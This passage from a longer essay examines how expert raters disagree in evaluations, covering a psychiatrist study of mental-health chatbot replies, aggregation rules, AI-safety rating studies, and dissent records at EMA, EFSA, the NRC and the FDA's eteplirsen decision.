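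Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one rater scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in strictness alone can produce a negative alpha. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another.

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and tended to pass replies that did no active harm even if they were not much help. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold reply if it made the user close the chat. C emphasised cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about a user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues regard all three outlooks as legitimate in psychiatry and conclude that the disagreement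 reflects them rather than measurement error.

### How far the ratings support that conclusion

C's ratings for boundaries are the best evidence that the experts applied different standards. C gave 332 replies the same score, which is too consistent to be chance. C's reason was that a chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to, so C gave high scores only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

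But ambiguous instructions could explain part of this gap. In the rubric, level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep and does recommend a doctor fits neither description. C may have relied on the words "no disclaimer" and A on the rest of the description. The researchers could have asked the psychiatrists separately what each reply contained and whether that was acceptable. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed about the contents, and any remaining disagreement would have been about standards.

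The harm ratings are harder to reconcile with the paper's account of the raters. In their results, Jafari and colleagues say that higher scores on these two factors mean more harm, and infer that C, who gave the highest scores, saw the replies as the most dangerous as well as the least adequate. But the rubric in their appendix defines 1 as likely death or irreversible harm and 5 as no foreseeable harm, and their methods section also makes 5 the best score. C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 therefore mean that, of the three raters, C saw the least harm in the replies. B, whose outlook centred on engagement, saw the most. C could have read the scale backwards, but would then have judged the typical reply close to lethal, which is implausible. So C was the strictest rater on disclaimers and empathy but the most lenient on harm, not uniformly strict as the paper describes.

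The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the outlook from the person. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the amount of random error is unknown. The psychiatrists also didn't discuss their ratings of the 360 replies afterwards, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement would have remained if they had. The interviews came after the ratings, so some of the reasons the psychiatrists gave may be explanations they worked out later.

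The ICC can also be low because the replies were similar. Suppose that strictness and everything else contribute a variance of 0.5. If the variance between replies is 0.2, the ICC is 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. If it is 2.0, the ICC is 2.0/2.5, or 0.80, although the raters disagree as much as before. On severity of harm, the psychiatrists' averages were all between 3.9 and 4.8 on a scale where 5 means harmless, so the set probably contained few really dangerous replies. The same psychiatrists might agree well about which replies are dangerous if they saw a wider range.

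Comparing two forms of the ICC can show how much of a low value comes from some raters being stricter than others. The "consistency" form ignores constant differences between raters, while the "absolute agreement" form counts them (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). If the consistency figure is clearly higher, some raters are systematically stricter. Jafari and colleagues report only absolute agreement, but the averages in the table clearly show that raters differed in strictness on boundaries.

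They also say that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. They measured disagreement by mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. Hallucinations had the highest deviation at 0.602, followed by suicidal thoughts at 0.598 and self-harm at 0.566, while ADHD had the lowest at 0.461. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but modest. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 have a deviation of 0.44, and ratings of 5, 4 and 3 have a deviation of 0.67. The claim has better support among the ten replies with the most disagreement, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm.

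Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. "Existence proof" is about right for the boundaries factor, where two trained psychiatrists consistently applied incompatible rules that they could defend. For the other seven factors, the study shows that agreement was low, but not how much of the disagreement was about values.

### How the aggregation rule changes the verdict

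Suppose three experts rate a reply and the pass mark is 3.5. Under a majority rule, the reply passes if at least two of them give it 3.5 or higher. Under a single-expert veto, one score below 3.5 fails it. The last row of the table uses the three psychiatrists' average ratings for boundaries. The pass mark is only for illustration, as the study had none.

| Scores | Mean | Median | Majority | Single-expert veto |
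|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2 | 3.67, pass | 4, pass | 2 of 3, pass | fail |
| 5, 3, 3 | 3.67, pass | 3, fail | 1 of 3, fail | fail |
| 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 | 3.16, fail | 3.54, pass | 2 of 3, pass | fail |

The mean depends on how far apart the experts' scores are, so one high score can outweigh two failing ones, as in the second row. It also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful when the lowest score for harm means that somebody may die. The median does not depend on how far the outlier is from the other scores. For the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, it would be the same whether the third had given a 0 or agreed with the other two. With an odd number of experts, the median gives the same verdict as a majority vote, because the middle score passes exactly when most of the scores do.

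A veto makes it less likely that a danger goes unnoticed, but it becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each expert has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing an acceptable reply, a panel of three fails it 27% of the time and a panel of ten 65% of the time. An evaluator who picks a rule therefore also chooses which kind of mistake to risk, as in the argument from inductive risk.

Recruiting more experts reduces random error, but it doesn't settle a disagreement about standards. Suppose everyone with A's outlook gives a reply 4 for boundaries and everyone with C's outlook gives it 2. A panel of four As and one C averages 3.6, which is a pass, while three As and two Cs average 3.2, which is a fail. Whoever chooses the proportions therefore decides whether the reply passes, and a larger panel in the same proportions would only give the same result more reliably.

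This is why Jafari and colleagues call aggregation a policy choice that determines "which errors the system makes and who bears the clinical risk". Strict rules about boundaries may stop some users from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but may also drive away people who have no other support. Looser rules may keep those people talking, but some may mistake the chatbot for a therapist. Averaging the two positions affects both groups, although nobody has argued that the result is the right compromise. Developers also train models and safety filters on such ratings, so the compromise can shape how a product behaves.

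Evaluators have to make a similar choice when they combine several scores for the same answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026) introduces a benchmark for Chinese medical AI and compares its scoring method with that of HealthBench, an earlier benchmark. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote marking criteria covering 5,000 health conversations, and an answer's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. ClinConsensus has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. The same answer can earn partial credit under HealthBench's method and none under ClinConsensus's, even if every physician agrees about each criterion.

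### Other panels

The HealthBench data include 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's creators had reported that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, depending on the topic.

Differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variance in these judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. So there was no general equivalent of psychiatrist C, who was consistently much stricter than the others on one factor. But the physicians may still have had different standards, since two can be equally strict overall while one objects to missed emergencies and the other to needless alarm.

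Borgohain and Mariathas use the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for these differences. Level noise is a difference in overall strictness, pattern noise is an individual's consistent reaction to particular kinds of case, and occasion noise is variation in the same person's judgment from one time to another. As in the psychiatrists' study, no physician judged the same case twice, so the 81.8% could be pattern noise, occasion noise or both. Occasion noise can be large. In an earlier study they cite, pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

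Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no such problem. They split on 13.4% when the medical question itself had no settled answer, about the same as usual. Supplying the missing information would therefore probably remove some disagreement, but not most of it, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

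Experts can also disagree with the public. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke an early chatbot into unsafe answers. They discarded 19 raters' work as careless. Each rater answered 16 safety questions per conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The researchers then compared the majority verdict with an in-house safety expert's label, which a pool of five experts had checked.

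The expert and the crowd differed on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. This imbalance is unlikely to be random error. However, the in-house experts also wrote the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter standard or known the company's rules better. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from careless rating and poor task design.

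The most direct evidence about why experts disagree comes from AI safety researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected human judgments to test whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals alone, discussed their differences in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, any two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

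Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work on future models | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
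| Confusing text | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading is a kind of error, unfamiliarity with earlier work is a difference in information, and giving considerations different weights is a difference in standards. Confusing text and an unclear task are close to ambiguous instructions. The largest category, disagreement about what to expect of a future model, doesn't fit neatly into these four causes of disagreement, since two researchers can have read all the same papers and still disagree. An experiment may eventually prove one of them right, though perhaps not before somebody has to make a decision.

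### More discussion, or separate ratings?

Evaluators can respond to disagreement by training raters for longer, asking them to discuss contested cases until they agree, or having another expert adjudicate. The case for doing so is that much disagreement is avoidable. In *TASTE*, misreading, unfamiliar work and unclear text or instructions accounted for 37% of disagreements. A better rubric might have narrowed the gap between psychiatrists A and C, and 90 minutes is not long to learn eight scales. A developer also has to turn the opinions it collects into one decision about each model.

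Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would have helped. They argue that the psychiatrists had already calibrated their ratings, that agreement would have required one of them to give up a defensible clinical view, and that adjudication assumes a correct answer exists. They also worry that long discussions produce conformity, so that the final ratings reflect who was most persuasive.

The results of *TASTE* partly support each side. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of two people who had not taken part in the same discussion, so partners could not raise it merely by giving in to each other. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. Averaging the two partners' original scores instead gave 57%, which suggests that discussion added something averaging could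 not. But each of these percentages is based on a few dozen comparisons, and across all levels of confidence, agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%.

Lack of time may have contributed to the disagreement. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the discussion site LessWrong calculated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

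For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which a researcher had strong confidence and a clear preference. This left 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. Selecting clear cases makes sense for a test that needs an answer key, but a developer that did the same in a safety evaluation would discard the cases that most need a decision.

Jafari and colleagues propose framework-declared annotation instead. Each expert states their outlook before rating anything, and the evaluator reports the ratings by outlook. For boundaries, the evaluator might report that a reply scored 4 with experts who accept an implied limit and 2 with experts who require an explicit disclaimer, which is much more informative than an average of 3. With several experts per outlook, the evaluator could also test whether the declared outlooks explain the disagreement, which was not possible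 with only three psychiatrists. If they do, experts who share an outlook should agree with each other more than with the rest.

The method needs more experts, who are expensive, and some of them may not know their own outlook well enough to declare it. Someone also has to decide which outlooks to include. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and community health workers might bring other outlooks.

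They suggest averaging ratings where agreement is adequate, and sending contested cases to a person or making the system behave more cautiously. By the usual 0.40 cutoff, though, none of their eight factors had adequate agreement for a single rater, and only six did after averaging. An evaluator would have to choose between the single-rater and averaged figures, and couldn't tell from the chosen figure alone whether low agreement came from a bad rubric or a difference in values.

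The two approaches work best in sequence. Experts can first rate alone, so that they don't influence each other's scores. They can then discuss the cases where they differ, while the evaluator corrects misreadings, supplies missing facts and rewrites unclear questions. If a disagreement remains, the evaluator can report each position with its reasons, much as some regulators publish dissents. Keeping the scores from before and after discussion would let others check whether experts changed their minds because of new information or just gave in.

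Somebody still has to turn the separate ratings into a decision. For a tool with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook suits it. This is harder for a general chatbot, whose next user may be curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger. Whoever makes the choice should set the aggregation rule before the ratings come in. If the pass mark is 3.5, a developer that has already seen scores of 5, 3 and 3 can pass by choosing the mean or fail by choosing the median.

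## Putting expert disagreement on the record

When a panel combines its members' judgments into one verdict, dissenting views are lost unless somebody writes them down. An official who sees only the words "safe enough" can't tell whether every expert agreed or half of them objected. A dissent record shows who disagreed, on which question and why, and whether the dispute was about facts or the normative standard.

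A vote count does not show why experts disagreed. If a panel splits 17 to 15, the fifteen may have doubted the data, or they may have believed the data but thought the risk too high. A statement of uncertainty describes what the evidence leaves open, but two experts can accept the same margin of error and still disagree about whether to approve a drug.

Knowing which kind of dispute it was tells the decision-holder whether to commission another study or to choose a standard and explain the choice.

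### How the EU's medicines committee publishes dissent

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. Its human medicines committee recommends whether to authorise a drug, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, then makes the legal decision. Each of the 27 member states appoints one committee member, and the committee can add up to five more for their expertise. EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) sets out how it reaches an opinion:

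1. One member, the rapporteur, evaluates the application and writes a report. For a new drug, a second member writes a critique or a separate report.
2. The committee tries to reach a consensus. At least two thirds of the voting members must be present or represented by a proxy.
3. If there is no consensus, members vote for or against. An opinion needs the support of more than half of all eligible members, including those who are absent.
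4. If no such majority supports authorisation, the opinion is negative. The burden of proof is therefore on the company.
5. Members who disagree with the opinion put their reasons in writing. EMA publishes these reasons and names the dissenters.
6. The company can ask for a re-examination, which a different rapporteur leads. It covers only the points that the company raises.

The rules make a dissent attributable and require reasons for it, but members don't have to say which reasons concern facts and which concern the standard, so readers have to work that out.

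### The split over donanemab

Donanemab, an Eli Lilly drug, clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It can also cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which doctors detect on scans and call ARIA. In the main 76-week trial, 36.8% of treated patients had ARIA, compared with 14.9% on placebo, according to Alzheimer Europe (2025), a patient organisation. The committee recommended against the drug in March 2025.

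Lilly asked for a re-examination and narrowed its application to exclude patients with two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of ARIA. On 24 July, a majority of the committee recommended approval, and sixteen members signed a dissent.

Members from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can record a dissent but cannot vote, and at least one of the sixteen dissenters must have been one of these members. The committee has at most 32 voting members and approval needs more than half of them, so no more than fifteen could have voted against, though the result was still close.

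Both sides relied on the same trial. As EMA's *Assessment report* (2025) shows, patients in the narrower group who took the drug lost an average of 10.8 points on the main scale of thinking and daily functioning, while those on placebo lost 13.5. The difference was 2.65 points, or about 20% less decline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 4.26 points. Both sides also counted seven deaths linked to ARIA or a large brain haemorrhage across the clinical programme, and both accepted that patients badly need a treatment. Their disagreements can be sorted as follows:

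| Question | Majority | Dissenters | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the benefit last? | Simulations showed positive effects after treatment stops | Long-term projections are too uncertain | Facts |
| Will precautions prevent the worst harm? | They can reduce the risk substantially | Some patients will still have ARIA, and some will die | Facts |
| Is one main trial enough? | The effect is "modest but robust" | Results from a single trial must be particularly compelling | Burden of proof |
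| Is the benefit large enough to matter? | Yes, and fewer patients moved to a worse stage of the disease | The difference is too small | Standard and method |
| Is it worth the risk? | Yes, with restrictions | No | Standard |

All seven deaths occurred in patients with one copy of ApoE4 or none, the group that the committee wanted to treat. The dissenters concluded that excluding people with two copies would not prevent the most serious harm. The majority pointed to other risk factors among those who died, such as high blood pressure and blood-thinning drugs, and added restrictions to address them. Lilly must also keep a safety registry and report on it by the end of 2031. The registry may settle part of the factual dispute, but the dissenters objected that patients would face a potentially fatal risk in the meantime.

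The dispute about the size of the benefit is harder to classify. The dissenters compared the 2.65 points with published thresholds for a meaningful change (5 points for patients with mild cognitive impairment and 9 for those with mild Alzheimer's). But those thresholds apply to one person's change, whereas 2.65 is a difference between group averages, so some patients could gain a lot and others nothing. The majority relied partly on another measure, the risk of moving to a worse stage, which was 38% lower in treated patients. The dissenters replied that picking out favourable secondary results after the trial can exaggerate a drug's benefit. Statisticians could help resolve both points, but somebody would still have to decide how much slowing of the disease justifies a small risk of a fatal bleed.

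The committee had already split in November 2024 over lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid. EMA's *Assessment report* (2024) lists sixteen signatories to that dissent too, and twelve people signed both. The main grounds were also much the same: a single trial, a small effect and some deaths. This consistency suggests that the twelve apply a stricter standard, though they may also share a factual doubt about whether clearing amyloid helps patients. Outsiders can make this comparison only because EMA publishes the names.

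The majority reports "general agreement" that donanemab had shown a clinical benefit, yet sixteen members questioned whether the effect was clinically relevant. A reader who stopped before the appendix, where the dissent appears, would get the wrong impression of how much the members agreed. It would be better to summarize the dissent beside the conclusion it disputes.

### When two public bodies disagree

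Dissent can also arise between organisations. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks in food. EU food law, Regulation 178/2002, requires it to publish minority opinions from its own scientific panels. Under Article 30, EFSA must also look out for possible conflicts with other scientific bodies, contact the body concerned, share the relevant information and try to resolve the difference. If the two bodies can't resolve it, they must publish a joint report on what they dispute and where the data are uncertain. When the other body is an EU agency, the report also goes to the Commission.

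EFSA had to use this procedure for bisphenol A, a chemical found in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. In 2023, it lowered the tolerable daily intake, the amount people can consume every day for life without expected harm, by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023) describes the likely effect as essentially a ban on bisphenol A in food packaging.

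Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed 200 nanograms instead. BeverageDaily's *'Bisphenol A in food is a health risk'* (2023) reported that this was one-twentieth of EFSA's old limit but 1,000 times the new one. EMA, which deals with bisphenol A because traces can pass from packaging into medicines, also opposed EFSA's change.

EFSA based its limit for bisphenol A on a study in which female mice received the chemical while pregnant and nursing. Their offspring had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in the spleen. In their joint report, EMA (2023), the two agencies agreed that these cells had increased in mice and that nobody had shown a direct causal link between the cells and the type of allergy they discussed. Both were also willing, in principle, to base a limit on an early biological change instead of waiting for a disease to appear.

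EFSA and EMA disagreed about how much evidence should connect the early change to the disease. EFSA thought the research as a whole was enough, because Th17 cells play a part in inflammatory conditions such as psoriasis and asthma. EMA wanted direct evidence that the change leads to the harm. It also pointed out that a large US research programme had found no immune damage in rats at low doses. EFSA replied that the programme hadn't examined Th17 cells in mice.

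The two agencies attributed their disagreement to differences in their guidelines, purposes and definitions of an adverse effect. EFSA looks for a dose that protects the whole population over a lifetime. EMA usually judges a particular medicine, for which the company has to supply standardised studies. How much proof of harm to require before protecting people is a choice about inductive risk, although neither agency described the dispute as one about values.

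BfR raised more objections that further research could settle. The mice had lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release bisphenol A, and had eaten feed that nobody had tested for it, so their true dose was unclear. To convert mouse doses into human ones, EFSA had used blood measurements from only one or two animals over a single hour. BfR calculated that this choice alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. If so, the remaining factor of 10 to 100 in the thousandfold gap comes from the choice of health effect and the treatment of uncertainty. A better study of mouse blood could narrow the first part of the gap, but it could not settle whether a change in the immune cells of an apparently healthy mouse counts as harm.

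The joint report left the decision to the Commission and the member states, which chose caution. Since January 2025, the EU has banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food, and the European Commission's *EU prohibition on the use and trade of Bisphenol A* (2025) gives EFSA's findings as the background to the ban. The ban also covers other bisphenols, and COT (2026), a British committee on toxic chemicals, describes their inclusion as precautionary.

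The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025) has since strengthened Article 30. A joint report must now also give the underlying reasons for the disagreement, including differences in method. If EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a substance meets the legal criteria for a hazard, the Commission can ask the European Chemicals Agency to propose a classification. These changes should make the reports more useful, but two agencies can still present a value judgment, such as the definition of "adverse" in the bisphenol A dispute, as a difference in method.

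### Dissent inside a nuclear regulator

An employee who contradicts a manager takes a greater personal risk than EMA's committee members, who vote as equals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, has two formal procedures for such employees.

The non-concurrence process applies before the agency makes a decision. Staff sign draft documents to show they agree with them. Anyone who disagrees can refuse to sign and explain why in writing. The objection then goes with the draft through the approval chain, so the official who makes the decision can see it along with any response from management.

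A differing professional opinion challenges a position the NRC has adopted. Any employee or contractor can file one. A three-person panel, with one member chosen from the employee's suggestions, reviews it and advises a senior manager, who must give a decision. The employee can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. If the employee agrees, the NRC can publish the file after removing sensitive information.

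Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California, used the second procedure in 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes assumed in its licence, and Peck argued that the plant did not meet its licence conditions. The agency rejected his appeal in 2014, saying that an earlier analysis of a stronger earthquake had already shown the plant to be safe. Much of the dispute was about which earthquake standard applied, so more data on the faults would not have resolved it.

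NRC policy forbids retaliation, but some employees who had used these procedures said in the agency's own surveys that doing so had hurt their careers. Such surveys can't measure the whole problem, because the people most afraid of retaliation may never file. For the same reason, a low number of filings doesn't show that staff agree with their managers.

### Recording disagreement about AI

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreements in its main text. It explains, for example, that expert opinion varies widely on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, but it doesn't identify which contributors hold which view. This is reasonable for a survey of a whole field that doesn't decide whether to release any particular model, but it would not be enough for a panel whose opinion leads to such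 a decision.

The EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, whose working rules are in Implementing Regulation 2025/454, is closer to that description. It can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then request information from the developer or evaluate the model. Minority views are especially important when the panel decides against an alert, because there is then no alert to attach a dissent to. EMA's rule avoids this problem because it applies to negative opinions as well as positive ones.

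Developers could record dissent too. The chemistry expert who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0, when two others rated it much higher, may have found the answers wrong, or correct but easy to find elsewhere. The first would be a dispute about chemistry, and the second would be partly about the baseline. A sentence of explanation from each expert would let readers tell which it was.

Two features of AI testing make this harder than it is at EMA. First, a full explanation of why a model could help with a weapon might help someone build one, so the developer could publish a summary and give the full reasons to a regulator or a vetted evaluator. Second, a company's testers, like NRC staff, work for the organisation whose decision they would be disputing. They might need a similar right to attach an objection to a release decision and to get an answer from someone outside their chain of command.

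### Trust, lobbying and posturing

Critics of published dissent worry that it weakens public trust. EU lawmakers gave this as one reason for changing Article 30. In the preamble to the 2025 regulation, they wrote that diverging opinions had reduced trust in scientific decision-making, but they cited no study. Some evidence supports the concern. In a 2020 review of research on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that showing disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects on audiences, while reporting error ranges or probabilities usually did no harm.

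But officials can't always keep a disagreement private. BfR had its own website and its own limit for bisphenol A, and the split was in the news as soon as EFSA published its opinion (Medical Xpress, *EU watchdogs disagree about health risk of Bisphenol A*, 2023). The dispute was going to be public, so the agencies could only choose whether to explain it jointly. Trust is also worth less if it depends on hiding something. A patient considering donanemab might reasonably want to know that nearly half of the committee thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

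The concern about lobbying also has some support. Plastics Europe, a trade association, attacked EFSA's limit by citing criticism from several public authorities, BeverageDaily reported. On the other side, a French consumer group cited EFSA's findings in a call to prohibit all bisphenols, according to Medical Xpress. The EU went ahead with its ban, so the published split did not let industry block it, though one case can't show how often lobbying succeeds. Lobbyists also don't need a published dissent. Several outside groups wrote to EMA's committee about donanemab before it gave its final opinion, and EMA reported that their points were already known and had not affected its conclusions.

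Experts who expect an audience may also exaggerate a disagreement to please supporters, or keep quiet about it. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found evidence that US Federal Reserve officials voiced less dissent in meetings after they learned that transcripts would become public. This is a good reason to keep the discussion private and publish only final positions with reasons. If experts gave their ratings alone before the discussion, no one would have to be the first to object in front of colleagues.

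Publishing dissenters' names is the hardest part to get right. Because the EMA published names, outsiders could see that the same twelve people had objected to two similar drugs. In AI, an evaluator's next contract may come from the company it has just criticised, so publishing names could discourage honest dissent. One compromise is to publish each dissenter's reasons, field and any financial ties, but give the names only to the body that oversees the decision.

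## Naming the person who decides

After experts have recorded a disagreement, someone still has to settle it. The standard is attributable only if outsiders can identify who decides, and that person should also sign the reasons for the choice. If a board approves a release without giving reasons, nobody can tell which standard it applied.

Different people may choose different parts of a standard. One sets the pass mark, another decides what to do with a borderline result, and a third accepts the remaining risk. Anthropic names only the office that makes the final determination, so its pass marks have no named owner.

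### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. It applies just as well to a company. If a released AI model helped someone cause a disaster, the virologist who rated it, the engineer who designed the test and the manager who summarised the results could all truthfully say that they had done only a small part.

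People commonly blame either whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. The person at the top may have known nothing about the problem, and each person can easily shrug off blame that falls on everyone. Thompson prefers to ask whether a particular official's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether that official acted knowingly and freely.

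Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers have been too quick to find gaps in individual responsibility, because several people can each be responsible for a different feature of an outcome. On this view, the virologist is responsible for the rating and the engineer for the test.

This is probably right as moral philosophy, but working out who contributed what takes a long investigation. An organisation can avoid much of that work by naming in advance the person who decides. Thompson's later book *Designing Responsibility* (2017) treats the problem as partly one of organisational design. Naming one person doesn't excuse the others, but it gives outsiders someone to question.

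### How the FDA approved eteplirsen

In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published an unusually full record of one such decision, about eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This genetic disease affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Their muscles make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from strain, so they lose the ability to walk and die in their teens, twenties or thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen to make the muscles of about 13% of patients produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

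Sarepta could seek accelerated approval, which is open to drugs for serious diseases. The FDA can grant it based on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The drug's effect on that measurement must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, and the company has to run further trials afterwards. No regulation defines "reasonably likely", so the official who applies the phrase also decides how much proof it requires.

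In April 2016, a committee of outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. The committee also voted on whether the clinical results proved that the drug worked, which would have justified ordinary approval. Seven members voted no, three voted yes and three abstained.

The FDA then asked for muscle samples from a newer trial. In the 12 boys with usable results, dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how analysts treated readings too low to measure. The FDA's review team unanimously recommended rejecting the application. Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, agreed, and so did his superior. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them in a signed memo on 14 July.

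Four days later, Unger appealed to an internal board under the acting chief scientist. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) reports the board's findings. The board's job was to check the procedure, not the science. It concluded that Unger had been able to make his case and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence, but it was troubled by how she had reached her decision. On 4 May, before she had seen even a draft of the reviews, she had told her staff that she intended to approve the drug. By the time she circulated her own draft in July, most of them saw no point in arguing.

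Luciana Borio added her personal view that the data did not support approval. The board urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science thoroughly or appoint a panel of experts to do it. Califf instead chose to "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority", according to Lincoln Daily News. In a memorandum dated 16 September, he found no reason to think that patients or other outsiders had unduly influenced Woodcock. He also warned that the flaws in Sarepta's research should not set a broad precedent. The FDA announced the approval three days later.

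### Which disagreements were about facts

Woodcock and Unger both accepted that a lack of dystrophin causes the disease, that the newer trial was well controlled, and that the drug had raised dystrophin by a very small amount. Neither knew the smallest increase that would help a patient.

Some of their disagreements were factual. An earlier study had followed 12 boys for several years, but most of the untreated samples used for comparison came from other boys, and all the untreated samples came from a different muscle. Woodcock thought this made the results less certain but still usable. Unger did not trust the results to show how much dystrophin the drug had produced. Among the boys who could still walk, Woodcock saw that those with more dystrophin had lost less function on a standard scale. Unger called the link between dystrophin and function poor and thought this was unsurprising with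 so few patients. A larger trial with better samples could have settled these points.

The main dispute was about proof. In the appeal, Unger (*Agency Scientific Dispute*, 2016) argued that Woodcock had to show why such a small increase in dystrophin was likely to help. He compared it to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a sidewalk under 10 inches of snow. Experts had proposed about 10% of normal dystrophin as the minimum for a measurable benefit, but Woodcock found no good evidence of a threshold in the published research. She concluded that even low levels were probably important, and that the law allowed flexibility for a fatal childhood disease with no approved treatment.

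She had already told the outside advisers why she leaned that way. She said that regulators work hard to avoid approving a drug that fails, but often give little thought to the mistake of rejecting one that works. Patients suffer most of the harm from that second mistake and traditionally have little say in the standard. This is the argument from inductive risk, made by an official with the power to act on it. Unger thought she had underestimated the first mistake. He expected false hope, infections from the tubes used for weekly infusions, and patients giving up steroids that helped them. He also feared that companies would stop running proper trials if such a small effect was enough for approval.

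Shortly before the approval, Unger asked Califf to put on record that this was "simply a judgment call by Dr. Woodcock", as BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta's DMD Drug* reported. He meant it as a criticism, but a refusal would have involved a judgment call too, because there was no known threshold and no definition of "reasonably likely". His complaint is stronger as a criticism of how she explained her decision. The board also thought that Woodcock had given a very limited rationale for inferring a probable benefit from a tiny increase in protein.

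The signed reasons were also incomplete. Woodcock told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", and that without approval it would not have enough money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs. Her decision memo did not mention the company's finances. The legal test is about benefit to patients, though funding may be a sensible concern when a disease has so few patients that companies struggle to fund research. The public learned of her concern about funding only because Unger appealed, the board interviewed her and the FDA released the file.

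Later evidence has not supported her prediction. Woodcock had written that trials of a related compound could help show whether extra dystrophin predicts a benefit. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that its confirmatory trial of two related drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, had missed its main goal. These drugs treat patients with different mutations than eteplirsen does, so the result doesn't prove that eteplirsen fails. The advocacy group Public Citizen has written that none of the five approved Duchenne drugs that rely on shortened dystrophin has shown a convincing clinical benefit over placebo.

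The disagreement continued after Califf's warning about precedent. Some FDA staff saw the review of golodirsen as a chance to correct the mistake they thought the agency had made with eteplirsen, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. The FDA rejected golodirsen at first, but Sarepta appealed and won.

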